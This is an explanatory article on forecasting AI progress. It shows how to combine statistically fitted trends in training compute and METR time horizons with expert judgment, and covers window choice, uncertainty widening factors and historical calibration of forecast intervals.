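# Combining fitted trends with expert judgment when setting the inputs of AI forecasting models

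## What does it mean to combine a fitted trend with judgment?

A forecasting model of AI progress takes a few measurable quantities, called *inputs*, and calculates a probability for each of many dates. The inputs are how fast developers increase the computing power used for training, how fast hardware gets cheaper, and how fast algorithms improve. Many of these inputs have a record of ten years or more, so a forecaster can fit a line to the record to estimate a growth rate and its statistical error. The rate and its error together are the *fitted trend*.

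Few forecasters use a fitted trend unchanged. They have opinions about future developments that past data cannot reflect, such as an electricity shortage or a surge in investment, so they adjust the trend's rate, widen its error, or both. Combining a trend with judgment means making those changes openly enough that someone else could see which part of the final distribution came from the data and which part came from the forecaster.

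### From inputs to a date

Most of these models use training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train one AI system. Some use *effective compute* instead, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. If a new method reaches the same result with half the operations, a given amount of physical compute provides twice as much effective compute.

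Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe the usual recipe: project when the available compute will reach some anchor point. In the most influential example, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model of 2020, the anchor comes from estimates of the human brain's computing capacity, and the target is *transformative AI*, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Stripped to its core, such a model is one division:

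$$t = \frac{\log_{10} R - \log_{10} C}{r_{\text{spending}} + r_{\text{hardware}} + r_{\text{algorithms}}}$$

Here R is the effective compute that the target requires, C is the effective compute of today's largest training run, and t is the number of years until the two meet. Each r is a growth rate in *orders of magnitude* (OOM) a year, where one OOM is a factor of ten. The rates add because the factors behind them multiply. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a nonprofit research institute, puts the growth of training costs at 3.5x a year and the growth of chip performance per dollar at 1.49x. Multiplied together, they give 5.2x, close to the 5x a year that the institute measures directly for the training compute of leading language models. (The figures cover different periods, so some of the agreement is luck.)

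Suppose the target needs a hundred times the compute of today's largest run, a gap of 2 OOM, with algorithmic progress set aside. The wait is 3.2 years if compute grows by 0.62 OOM a year and 5 years if it grows by 0.40. A full model draws every input at random from its distribution thousands of times and calculates a date for each draw. The forecast is the distribution of those dates. Because the wait is the gap divided by the growth rate, a symmetric error in the rate produces an asymmetric error in the date. If the rate is 0.40 plus or minus 0.10, the wait ranges from 4 to 6.7 years, which is 1 year shorter to 1.7 years longer than the 5-year estimate.

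Sarma and colleagues describe models like Cotra's as extremely sensitive to their input parameters, and note that modest changes to the biological estimates can shift her forecast dates by decades.

### Straight lines and conversions

A quantity that grows by the same factor g every year traces a curve on ordinary graph paper and a straight line on a logarithmic scale, since

$$\log_{10} C_t = \log_{10} C_0 + r\,t, \qquad r = \log_{10} g$$

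The slope r is the growth rate in OOM a year. In Epoch AI's data, the image classifier AlexNet (September 2012) took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train and the language model GPT-3 (May 2020) took 3.1 × 10²³. That is an increase of about 660,000 times, or 5.8 OOM, in 7.7 years, so the slope between them is 0.76 OOM a year. A regression estimates the slope from all the points at once, choosing the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances. The fit is done on the log scale so that a miss by a factor of two counts the same in 2012 as in 2020, because on the raw scale the few largest models would determine the line.

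Authors quote the same rate in three forms, and the conversions are short:

- from growth factor to OOM a year: r = log₁₀ g
- from OOM a year to growth factor: g = 10ʳ
- from OOM a year to *doubling time* in months: 12 × log₁₀ 2 / r, or about 3.6 / r

For a cost that falls at a constant rate, the last formula gives the *halving time*.

### The running example

The running example is a trend that Epoch AI fitted in May 2024 to the training compute of frontier models, which it defined as models in the top ten by training compute at their release. It found a slowdown around 2018 and growth of 4.2x a year afterwards, with a 90% interval from 3.6x to 4.9x. In base-10 logs, that is 0.62 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.69. The edge of a normal distribution's 90% interval is 1.645 standard errors from its centre, so dividing the interval's half-width of 0.067 by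 1.645 gives a standard error of about 0.041.

A hypothetical expert believes that training compute will grow by 0.40 OOM a year over the next five years, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Her 90% interval is 1.7x to 3.7x a year, which barely touches the fit's interval.

| | Growth factor a year | OOM a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted trend, frontier models after 2018 | 4.2x | 0.62 | 5.8 months |
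| Invented expert, next five years | 2.5x | 0.40 | 9.0 months |
| Newest fit, frontier language models since 2020 | 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49x | 0.17 | 1.7 years |

The 2024 fit is an illustration, not the current best estimate. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x for the newest figure, in the third row. That figure covers only language models, so it does not simply replace the older one.

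### Three kinds of uncertainty

Extending the 4.2x-a-year line for five years gives growth by a factor of about 1,300. How wrong could that forecast be?

The true past rate may differ from the estimate. If the true slope since 2018 is one standard error away from 0.62, a five-year projection will be off by 5 × 0.041, or about 0.2 OOM, which is a factor of 1.6.

Then there is scatter, because single models never sit exactly on the line. Epoch AI extended a 4x trend from GPT-3 and got 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4; its estimate for GPT-4 itself is 2 × 10²⁵. That is a miss by a factor of two, or half a year of growth. (It is no test of the trend, since GPT-4 was among the data that produced the rate.)

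Finally, the growth rate may change. If the expert is right, compute grows by a factor of 100 in five years, and the extended trend line overshoots by a factor of 13. Over five years, a possible change in the rate is a much larger source of error than the other two.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the first two kinds as a formula. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by a constant amount μ plus a random shock n. A forecast τ years ahead then misses by

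$$\text{error} = \tau(\mu - \hat{\mu}) + \sum_{i=1}^{\tau} n_i$$

where μ̂ is the estimated rate. The first term is the error in the past rate, and it grows in proportion to the horizon. The second is the scatter, which here accumulates, because a random walk never returns to its old line after a shock. (In an ordinary regression on dates, one year's surprise leaves no trace on the next.) If the estimate rests on m yearly changes, the expected squared error is proportional to τ²/m + τ, so the two parts are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back. The formula has no term for a change in μ. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends do break, and they leave the breaks out of the equations, though not out of their tests.

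A confidence interval on a past rate covers only uncertainty about that past rate. Epoch AI obtained its interval by resampling its set of models 1,000 times and refitting the line each time. All of those models already existed in May 2024, so the interval measures how much the slope depends on which of them happened to be in the sample and gives no information about the rate in 2027.

The interval of 3.6x to 4.9x a year may not even cover the past very well. Epoch AI had left out two Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, as untypical. Including them, its best fit since 2018 was 3.3x a year, which is outside the interval. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016) explains that a *prediction interval*, unlike a confidence interval, should ideally allow for random errors, the wrong choice of model, and the chance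 that a model which suited the past stops being right.

### The case for judgment, and the case against it

A regression on dates estimates a growth rate without accounting for its causes. About a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2020 came from longer training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, and runs much longer than a year look unlikely under current conditions. Once runs stop lengthening, growth of 4.8x a year would fall to about 3x, unless developers add hardware faster to compensate. (Removing a third of the logarithmic growth gives 2.8x, while dividing 4.8x by the 1.4x annual growth in run length gives 3.4x.) A forecaster who knows this has a reason to choose a rate below the fitted one, which the regression alone can't provide.

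Chip sales are a second case. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If training runs kept growing at 5x a year and chip sales at 2.5x, the largest run would double every year relative to a quarter's worth of new chips, which cannot last indefinitely. The invented expert's 0.40 OOM a year assumes that growth in training compute soon slows to the pace of chip sales. She could be wrong about how soon, but she has a reason for her number. Epoch AI itself offered its 2024 rate as a baseline that forecasters would still have to adjust for bottlenecks and speed-ups.

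Experts, however, go wrong in ways that a regression does not. Farmer and Lafond list shared information, herding and vested interest as sources of error, and give the example of nuclear power in the United States, where cost forecasts were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. They also argue that long-run trends in technology are consistent enough to forecast without knowing the particular story behind each one. They support this with *hindcasts*, forecasts made from old data only and then scored against what happened, for 53 technologies. But they included only technologies whose costs fell significantly over the whole record, which favours trends that lasted.

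Surveys about AI give further reason for caution about expert judgment. Sarma and colleagues report, from limited data, that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they are asked. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date differed by 69 years between a question about machines outperforming humans at every task and a question about the full automation of labour. These results count only partly against using experts to set a model's inputs, because they concern a distant and ill-defined event. A growth rate over five years is much easier to judge, and also easier to check, since the first results come in within a year or two.

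The objection that experts are overconfident is harder to dismiss. The expert's standard deviation of 0.10 is her own judgment, and there are no residuals to check it against. But statistical intervals can also be too narrow. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) reports that, for one common family of time series models, intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% contained the outcome only 71% to 87% of the time. An expert's overconfidence is therefore not a reason to trust the fit's error bar instead.

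Farmer and Lafond want the two methods used side by side. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) surveyed specialists in successive rounds of questionnaires, and they more or less agreed. They found statistical methods more promising and saw real benefit in adding judgment. However, only 15 people took part, and they rated the methods without testing them.

Combining a fitted trend with an expert's estimate risks *double-counting* evidence. An expert on AI hardware has almost certainly seen Epoch AI's chart, and her 0.40 may be the charted rate minus a deduction for the obstacles she foresees. If so, treating her estimate and the fit as independent would make the combined distribution narrower than the evidence warrants.

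### Where judgment enters

A forecaster can exercise judgment at six points, and in published models it is often spread over several of them.

- Era: the forecaster decides which years to fit, and so which past the future is supposed to resemble.
- Width: a *widening factor* multiplies the standard error of the fit, to cover the errors that the fit leaves out.
- Centre: the forecaster moves the rate itself, either by hand (*shading*) or by Bayes' rule from an *informative prior*, a distribution that states real belief before the data at hand come in.
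- Shape: one bell curve may give way to a *mixture* of scenarios, such as continuation and slowdown, each with a stated probability.
- Limits: a *ceiling* marks the physical or economic point beyond which the forecaster thinks the trend cannot go on.
- Weights: when the fit and the expert each supply a whole distribution, somebody has to decide how much each one counts, and whether to average the two (a *linear pool*) or to multiply them (a *logarithmic pool*).

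## Which part of history should the trend be fitted to?

Forecasters have to choose which years to include before they can run a regression, and in AI data that choice often changes the growth rate by more than the statistical error. In the running example, growth is 4.2x a year since 2018, or 3.3x with the two AlphaGo systems included, while Epoch AI got 5.3x from a single straight line through the years 2010 to May 2024. The three rates are 0.62, 0.52 and 0.72 OOM a year, so the highest and lowest differ by 0.20, five times the standard error of the 4.2x fit. Over five years, the difference between the highest and lowest rates compounds to a factor of 11, compared with a factor of 4.7 between the ends of the 4.2x fit's 90% interval.

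### The compute record

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, reported that training compute had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Their estimate drew on about 15 models. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) used more than 120 and found a doubling time of 5 to 6 months, so analyses that relied on the OpenAI figure had overstated the pace roughly twofold.

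The same work, by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, split the record into three eras. Until about 2010, training compute doubled every 20 months or so, close to Moore's law. With deep learning, the doubling time fell to about 6 months. From 2015 or 2016, a group of very large corporate models appeared that used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as other models of the same year. Training compute in this group grew more slowly, doubling about every 10 months.

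All of these rates were published by February 2022, so GPT-4, released the following year, is a fair test of them. The forecasts start from GPT-3's training compute of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 34 months before GPT-4.

| Rate | Doubling time | Growth over five years | Forecast for GPT-4, starting from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 estimate | 3.4 months | 200,000x | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Deep learning era | 6 months | 1,000x | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
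| Large-scale models | 10 months | 64x | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Before deep learning | 20 months | 8x | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Against Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵, the six-month rate comes within a factor of 1.3, and OpenAI's rate is about fifteen times too high. The awkward row is the third. A careful forecaster in 2022 might well have preferred the ten-month trend, since it was the most recent and covered the very kind of model in question, and she would have been too low by a factor of six. (It is only one model, and a different starting point would change all four misses.)

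Under the top-ten definition that Epoch AI adopted in 2024, estimated growth was 4.2x a year, up from 2.3x over roughly the same years. Epoch AI warned that neither the growth rates nor the date of the slowdown was robust. The best-fitting break was in January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Allowing the line to jump as well as bend widened the interval to September 2014 through June 2020 and raised estimated growth after the break to 4.8x a year.

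Choosing the break date freely can make a fit unusable. For the broader set of notable models, Epoch AI selected the best break separately in each resample of the data. The interval for recent growth ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year, because the best break in some resamples came as late as October 2023, leaving only a few months of models to determine the slope. Epoch AI kept the single straight line for that set.

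### From five hours to a working month

An AI model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes. In January 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published new time horizon estimates and doubling times for three periods (METR 2026). Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes.

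Suppose the question is when the horizon will reach a working month of 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. The number of doublings needed is

$$n = \log_2 \frac{10{,}020}{320} \approx 4.97$$

and the wait is n times the doubling time.

| Data since | Doubling time | Wait from November 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 976 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 650 days | September 2027 |
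| 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 days | February 2027 |

The dates span 17 months. For the middle window, METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which means AI would reach a time horizon of one working month between May 2027 and February 2028. The dates from the other two windows fall outside that range. Uncertainty about the starting point matters less than the choice of window. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, which at the middle rate shifts the date by four months in one direction or five in the other.

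The short windows also depend heavily on the choice of test tasks. METR had just enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and on the old suite the doubling times were 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new suite lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the fitted trend steeper. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and reused their old values.

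These doubling times also predate METR's (2026) correction in March of a curve-fitting error that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The correction cut recent values by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon would be 256 minutes, and reaching the working month would take an additional third of a doubling, which adds one month at the fast rate and two at the slow rate. The slopes would also flatten a little.

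A newer starting point narrows the gap but doesn't close it. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Reaching a working month from there takes 3.8 doublings, and the trends fitted to the three windows put that in February 2028, June 2027 and January 2027. But METR's interval for that model runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the latest apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks. The chart is therefore a poor guide to which window has forecast 2026 best.

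### Ways of weighting the past

A single window is the crudest scheme. With a window that opens in January 2024, a model released that month counts in full and one released the month before counts for nothing. Decaying weights remove the cliff. Each observation gets the weight

$$w_i = 2^{-a_i/H}$$

where aᵢ is its age in years and H is a half-life that the forecaster picks. Imagine a quantity that doubled once a year for five years and then four times a year for two. The plain average over the seven years is 1.86 doublings a year, or one every 197 days, which happens to match METR's longest window. Weighting the yearly rates with a half-life of four years gives 162 days, two years gives 138, and one year gives 112. So the judgment is still there; it now sits in H. Averaging METR's three windows amounts to much the same thing, because they are nested and the data since 2024 enter all three.

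Another way to handle doubt about the window is to use a mixture, which keeps each window's answer separate. If each window gets a probability of one third, so does each date in the table, and the forecast keeps the 17-month spread that an average would hide.

Averaging has a further trap, since the result depends on what gets averaged. Take only the longest and the shortest window:

$$\frac{196.5 + 88.6}{2} \approx 143 \text{ days}, \qquad \frac{2}{\frac{1}{196.5} + \frac{1}{88.6}} \approx 122 \text{ days}$$

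Averaging the doubling times puts the working month in November 2027 (left-hand figure), while averaging the growth rates, in doublings per day, puts it in July 2027 (right-hand figure). Averaging growth rates is correct if AI progress will spend half of the coming *time* at each pace, and averaging doubling times is correct if half of the coming *doublings* will happen at each pace. If one of the two rates will hold throughout but nobody knows which, the average doubling time gives the expected wait, and the average growth rate gives the expected logarithm of the horizon on a given date. A forecaster who reports "the average of the two trends" therefore has to say which average she used.

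These schemes all use age as a proxy for relevance. A forecaster can instead judge relevance directly by identifying what drove growth in each era and whether it still operates. For example, the training compute of language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024 in Epoch AI's data, but they started far below the largest AI systems and caught up around 2020, after which the top ten grew about 5x a year. The catch-up is over, so the 9.5x rate is a poor guide to future growth. Epoch AI suggests that growth at the frontier as a whole slowed in 2018 because early experiments were small relative to the hardware already available, while growth beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters. It is not confident in that explanation, so discarding the years before 2018 on that basis is uncertain too.

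Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, may also explain the time-horizon speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures and found that a separate line for reasoning models fit best on three of them. Those models improved two to three times as fast as the others. They also started with a one-off jump, which can inflate a trend fitted to a short window. In a two-year window, a single jump worth one doubling at the midpoint adds 0.75 doublings a year to the fitted slope, even if no such jump happens again. Even a plausible cause may not last. If part of the speed-up came from shifting compute into a new kind of training, that part ends when the shift is complete. Epoch AI has published a projection in which progress reverts to an older rate, and Cotra had to choose between an old and a recent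 trend for hardware prices.

### Present causes and few data points

The best argument for recent data is that they reflect the methods, budgets and companies that will produce the next models. The recent trend would also have given a better forecast than the longer one. METR's original trend, published in March 2025, had horizons doubling about every seven months, which would have meant growth of 2.4x over the next nine months. Actual growth was about 6x, according to METR's 2026 note on the limits of the measure. A four-month doubling time, the pace since 2024, would have given 4.8x. The faster pace also doesn't seem to be specific to METR's tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) found doubling times of 2 to 6 months in science questions, mathematics contests and other programming tests. However, all of those results come from the same few generations of models,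 so they are not evidence that the pace holds over a longer period.

Against recent data stands the arithmetic of short windows. For n evenly spaced observations with scatter σ over a window of T years, the standard error of the slope is roughly

$$\text{SE}(\hat r) \approx \frac{\sigma}{T}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n}}$$

Halving the window halves both T and n, which multiplies the error by 2.8. In Epoch AI's data on notable models, compute has grown 4.1x a year since 2010, with a 90% interval from 3.7x to 4.6x. The estimate for the period after February 2022 is almost the same, 4.4x, but its interval runs from 1.5x to 11.8x, more than nine times as wide on a log scale.

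The last points in a short window determine much of the fitted slope, and for time horizons they are also the least reliable. In its March note, METR tried a range of reasonable alternatives to its method, and most of them lowered the estimated horizons of recent models. Excluding the publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while the estimates for most models changed by 5% to 10%. METR suspects the drop is due to a few tasks on which Opus 4.6 does unusually well. Errors that inflate only the newest point make the growth rate fitted to a short window too high, and widening its uncertainty interval symmetrically would not correct that.

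Short windows also make it easy for forecasters to pick the answer they want, even unintentionally. Anyone who looks at a chart before choosing the starting year will notice the bend that suits what they already believe. Forecasters also choose a success rate, which can change whether a model appears to be ahead of the trend. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 lay slightly above the trend at 50% success, but on the trend or slightly below it at 80%.

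Evidence from November 2026 has the same difficulty. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and found that the company's capability index, a composite of benchmark scores, had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. The ratio could mean that even a trend fitted to data since 2024 is too slow, but it could also reflect a low baseline. METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The estimate also depends on which models are included. It was about 1.7 before the latest unreleased models were added, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Other recent data suggest slower progress. Naam argues in *The Most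 Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon on OpenAI's real internal tasks, at 80% success, grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

The longer record worked better in the compute case and the shorter one in the time-horizon case, so neither "use the latest data" nor "use all the data" is a safe rule. The choice should probably depend a lot on how far ahead the forecast reaches. If the pace changes every few years, as it has in both records, the recent rate is the natural guide to the next year, but a ten-year forecast will span several changes and needs the long record to estimate their typical size.

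### Fixing the rule in advance

The simplest safeguard is to write down the window, the half-life or the probabilities, and which models count, before calculating the date. A forecaster who has already seen the chart can at least publish the result for every reasonable window, as METR did.

Hindcasting tests the rule itself. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to an early part of the record. It scored their predictions on all the later data, then added one observation to the early part and repeated the process until the data ran out. It measured errors at several forecast distances but decided in advance to judge the curves by their errors at six months. It also prepared each dataset in four ways and checked whether dropping any single observation, or any block of a tenth of the daily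 values, would change which curve did best. A curve that beat the leader in at least 5% of those checks counted as one of the best.

With these precautions, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of the four measures, and the result held across all four ways of preparing the data. But several faster-than-linear curves fitted about equally well, and Epoch AI declined to name a precise growth rate. On the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best.

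The same procedure could compare windows or half-lives, but it could not correct for hindsight in the list of candidates. Few people in 2023 would have thought to include a separate line for reasoning models, which is an obvious candidate in 2026. Six months is also a short test for a long forecast. The working month is 14 to 32 months after November 2025, depending on the window, and a rule that performs best over six months may still miss the next change in the trend's pace.

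## How much wider than the statistical interval should the distribution be?

The 4.2x-a-year fit has a standard error of 0.041 OOM a year. That would be the right width for a forecast only if the forecaster had picked the right years, the right models and the right shape of line, and if the causes of growth were going to stay as they were. A widening factor k replaces the standard error with a larger standard deviation:

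$$\sigma = k \times \text{SE}$$

The running example takes σ = 0.15, so k is about 3.7. The central estimate for five years of growth stays at 3.1 OOM, but the 90% range widens from 2.8–3.5 OOM (600–2,800x) to 1.9–4.4 OOM (80–22,000x). The invented expert's rate of 0.40, which was more than five standard errors below the fitted rate, is now 1.5 standard deviations below it. Whether 3.7 is a sensible factor depends on how wrong such intervals have been in the past, and why.

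### What the standard error leaves out

Some of the error comes from choosing which data to include. Leaving out the two AlphaGo systems raised Epoch AI's slope by two and a half standard errors, a shift that resampling the remaining models could not reveal.

Measurement error adds further uncertainty, because many developers keep their training compute secret and Epoch AI has to estimate it. An error that multiplied every estimate by the same factor would not change the slope, but one that grew steadily to a factor of two between 2018 and 2024 would change it by 0.05 OOM a year. In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, the physicist Alexander Shlyakhter (1994) distinguishes such systematic errors from random ones, which average out, and from blunders. Researchers discover systematic errors only gradually, as independent groups compare results, so published error bars always omit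 some of them. For example, physicists at CERN's LEP collider measured the mass of the Z boson for years before anyone realised that passing trains were disturbing the magnets.

The form of the model may also be wrong. A test on freerangestats.info isolated this effect by fitting a standard type of time series model to the first 90 observations of each of 10,000 simulated series and forecasting the last 10. When the software was given the correct form, the intervals contained the outcome almost as often as they should. When it had to choose the form from the data, coverage was noticeably lower, and it declined further at longer horizons.

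In that simulation, the same process generated all 100 observations. We can't be sure that this holds for training compute. If training runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow more slowly than the fitted trend, and the earlier data would contain no sign of the change. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) makes the general point that forecasts are often less accurate than the fit to past data suggests.

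### How often error bars have missed

Physical constants offer an unusually clean test of reported uncertainties, because later measurements are precise enough to stand in for the truth. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that physicists had consistently reported uncertainties smaller than their actual errors. Their "surprise index", the share of new results that lie more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one, should be 2%. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, put the actual values in that study at roughly 10% to 40%. The blog Overcoming Bias reports a wider spread for the same study. In its breakdown, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside a 98% interval, and the share in seven smaller sets ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

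Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared 340 pairs of old and new measurements from nuclear and particle physics. Between 15% and 30% of the new values were more than two standard deviations from the old ones, compared with the 5% that a normal distribution predicts. About 5% were more than four standard deviations away, which is about 700 times as many as a normal distribution predicts. These figures understate how often large errors occurred, because Shlyakhter excluded every case that was off by more than ten standard deviations.

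Forecasts did worse than measurements. Shlyakhter checked United Nations population projections for 1985 and US government energy projections for 1990. The projections gave low, reference and high values without probabilities, so he assumed a 68% chance that the true value would lie between low and high. On that assumption, the curve that best fits the errors puts nearly half of the outcomes more than two standard deviations from the reference value. If the forecasters thought the true value was more than 68% likely to fall within their ranges, they were even more overconfident.

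Those ranges came from running a model under different assumptions, so they are closer to scenarios than to regression errors. The M-competitions, in which forecasters apply rival methods to the same large collection of time series, test statistical intervals directly. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* examined the 1,001 series from the first competition. About as many observations fell outside the intervals as theory predicts within the fitted data, but far more did in the forecasts, for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

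R-bloggers reports that nominal 95% intervals have a coverage of only 71% to 87%. If errors are normally distributed, an interval with 87% coverage has to be 1.3 times as wide to reach 95%, and one with 71% coverage 1.9 times as wide. But according to INSEAD (2018), the two most accurate methods in the fourth competition got their 95% intervals right, and were the first known to do so.

### Choosing a factor

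The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements of particle properties, derives a factor from disagreement. Given N measurements xᵢ with standard errors σᵢ and weighted average x̄, it calculates

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N-1}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(x_i - \bar{x})^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the errors are the right size, S should be near 1. The group multiplies the errors by S only when S is greater than 1. When the disagreement is very large, the group's policy, which Science 2.0 quotes, allows it to drop the average or make an educated guess at the error.

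Epoch AI's three growth rates for frontier compute (3.3x, 4.2x and 5.3x a year) can serve as the measurements. Giving each a standard error of 0.041 produces S = 2.5 and a widened standard deviation of 0.10. Because the three fits share most of their data, a forecaster can't also use the smaller error that comes from averaging three independent results. An error common to all three fits would not increase S.

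The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used a rougher convention in its 2013 report. It took the range covering 90% of its models' temperature projections and called it only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%. Under a normal distribution, a 90% range reaches 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre and a 66% range reaches 0.954, so the convention implies widening the distribution by a factor of up to 1.7. This factor is easy to apply, but it reflects a judgment about climate models, and there is no particular reason to expect it to suit AI hardware.

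Past forecasts provide a more direct estimate. Farmer and Lafond estimated the rate of progress in 53 technologies from five yearly changes at a time, forecast up to 20 years ahead, then moved forward a year and repeated the exercise, making 6,391 forecasts in all. If K is the estimated size of a yearly shock, m the number of yearly changes and τ the horizon, the plain random walk predicts

$$E\left[\frac{\text{error}^2}{K^2}\right] = \frac{\tau\,(m-1)(m+\tau)}{m\,(m-3)}$$

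The actual squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. They raised one autocorrelation parameter until the predicted errors matched the observed ones, which required a value of 0.63. Direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged about 0.25. The match is therefore partly a result of the fitting, although a single parameter had to fit the errors at all 20 horizons.

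In the running example, suppose that 0.041 were the error of a rate estimated from the six yearly changes between 2018 and 2024. The yearly shock would be 0.041 × √6, or 0.10 OOM. For a five-year forecast, the formula gives 15.3. Doubling that to match the hindcasts and taking the square root gives 5.5 shocks, or 0.55 OOM. Over five years, this is 0.11 OOM a year, which is 2.7 times the statistical error. The correction is based on technology costs and may not fit training compute, which also depends on how much companies decide to spend.

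Shlyakhter's method also relies on past errors but changes the shape of the distribution. He supposes that the true standard deviation is t times the reported one, where t is at least 1 and unknown, with a spread of u around that minimum. For u of 1 or more, the chance of missing by more than x reported standard deviations is, for x of at least 3, roughly

$$P(|\text{error}| > x) \approx e^{-x/(0.7u + 0.6)}$$

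Physical measurements fit u = 1, and population and energy projections fit u = 3. A 90% interval should therefore extend 3.0 reported standard deviations on either side of the estimate for u = 1 and 6.2 for u = 3, compared with the usual 1.645.

| Basis | Factor for the 90% range | Growth a year | OOM over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit alone | 1 | 3.6x–4.9x | 2.8–3.5 |
| IPCC convention | 1.7 | 3.2x–5.5x | 2.5–3.7 |
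| Shlyakhter, measurements (u = 1) | 1.8 | 3.2x–5.6x | 2.5–3.7 |
| Scale factor from three fits | 2.5 | 2.8x–6.2x | 2.3–4.0 |
| Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts | 2.7 | 2.8x–6.4x | 2.2–4.0 |
| Judgment (σ = 0.15) | 3.7 | 2.4x–7.4x | 1.9–4.4 |
| Shlyakhter, projections (u = 3) | 3.8 | 2.3x–7.5x | 1.8–4.4 |

The judged value of 0.15 gives the second-widest range in the table, close to the one from population and energy projections. That seems defensible for a quantity that depends on corporate budgets and electricity supply, though there is also evidence for 0.10. The low factors come from settings where the underlying quantity stays the same, or from a convention designed for another purpose.

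Judgment alone is a poor way to set the width, because people's ranges tend to be too narrow. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when researchers ask experts or lay people for a 98% range, 20% to 45% of the true values typically fall outside it. Weather forecasters do much better, but they make many similar forecasts and learn the outcome quickly. A forecaster who favors a width of 0.15 should at least translate it into odds: a 5% chance that compute grows by less than 2.4x a year, and a 5% chance that it grows by more than 7.4x.

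### Fatter tails, or one wider side

Multiplying the standard deviation widens the whole distribution, including the middle. That is right when the whole fit is doubtful, for example because several reasonable fitting windows give different rates. If the forecaster thinks the fit is probably about right but might be badly wrong, fatter tails express that belief better.

The distributions in the bottom two rows of the table have nearly the same 90% range but different shapes. Half of the probability is within 0.10 OOM a year of the fitted rate under the normal curve with σ = 0.15, and within 0.08 under Shlyakhter's curve with u = 3. But the chance that the true rate differs from the fitted rate by more than 0.45 OOM a year, which would mean growth below 1.5x or above 12x a year, is 0.3% under the normal curve and nearly 2% under Shlyakhter's. That difference may matter more than the 90% range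 for a model that has to give the probability of a very early or very late date.

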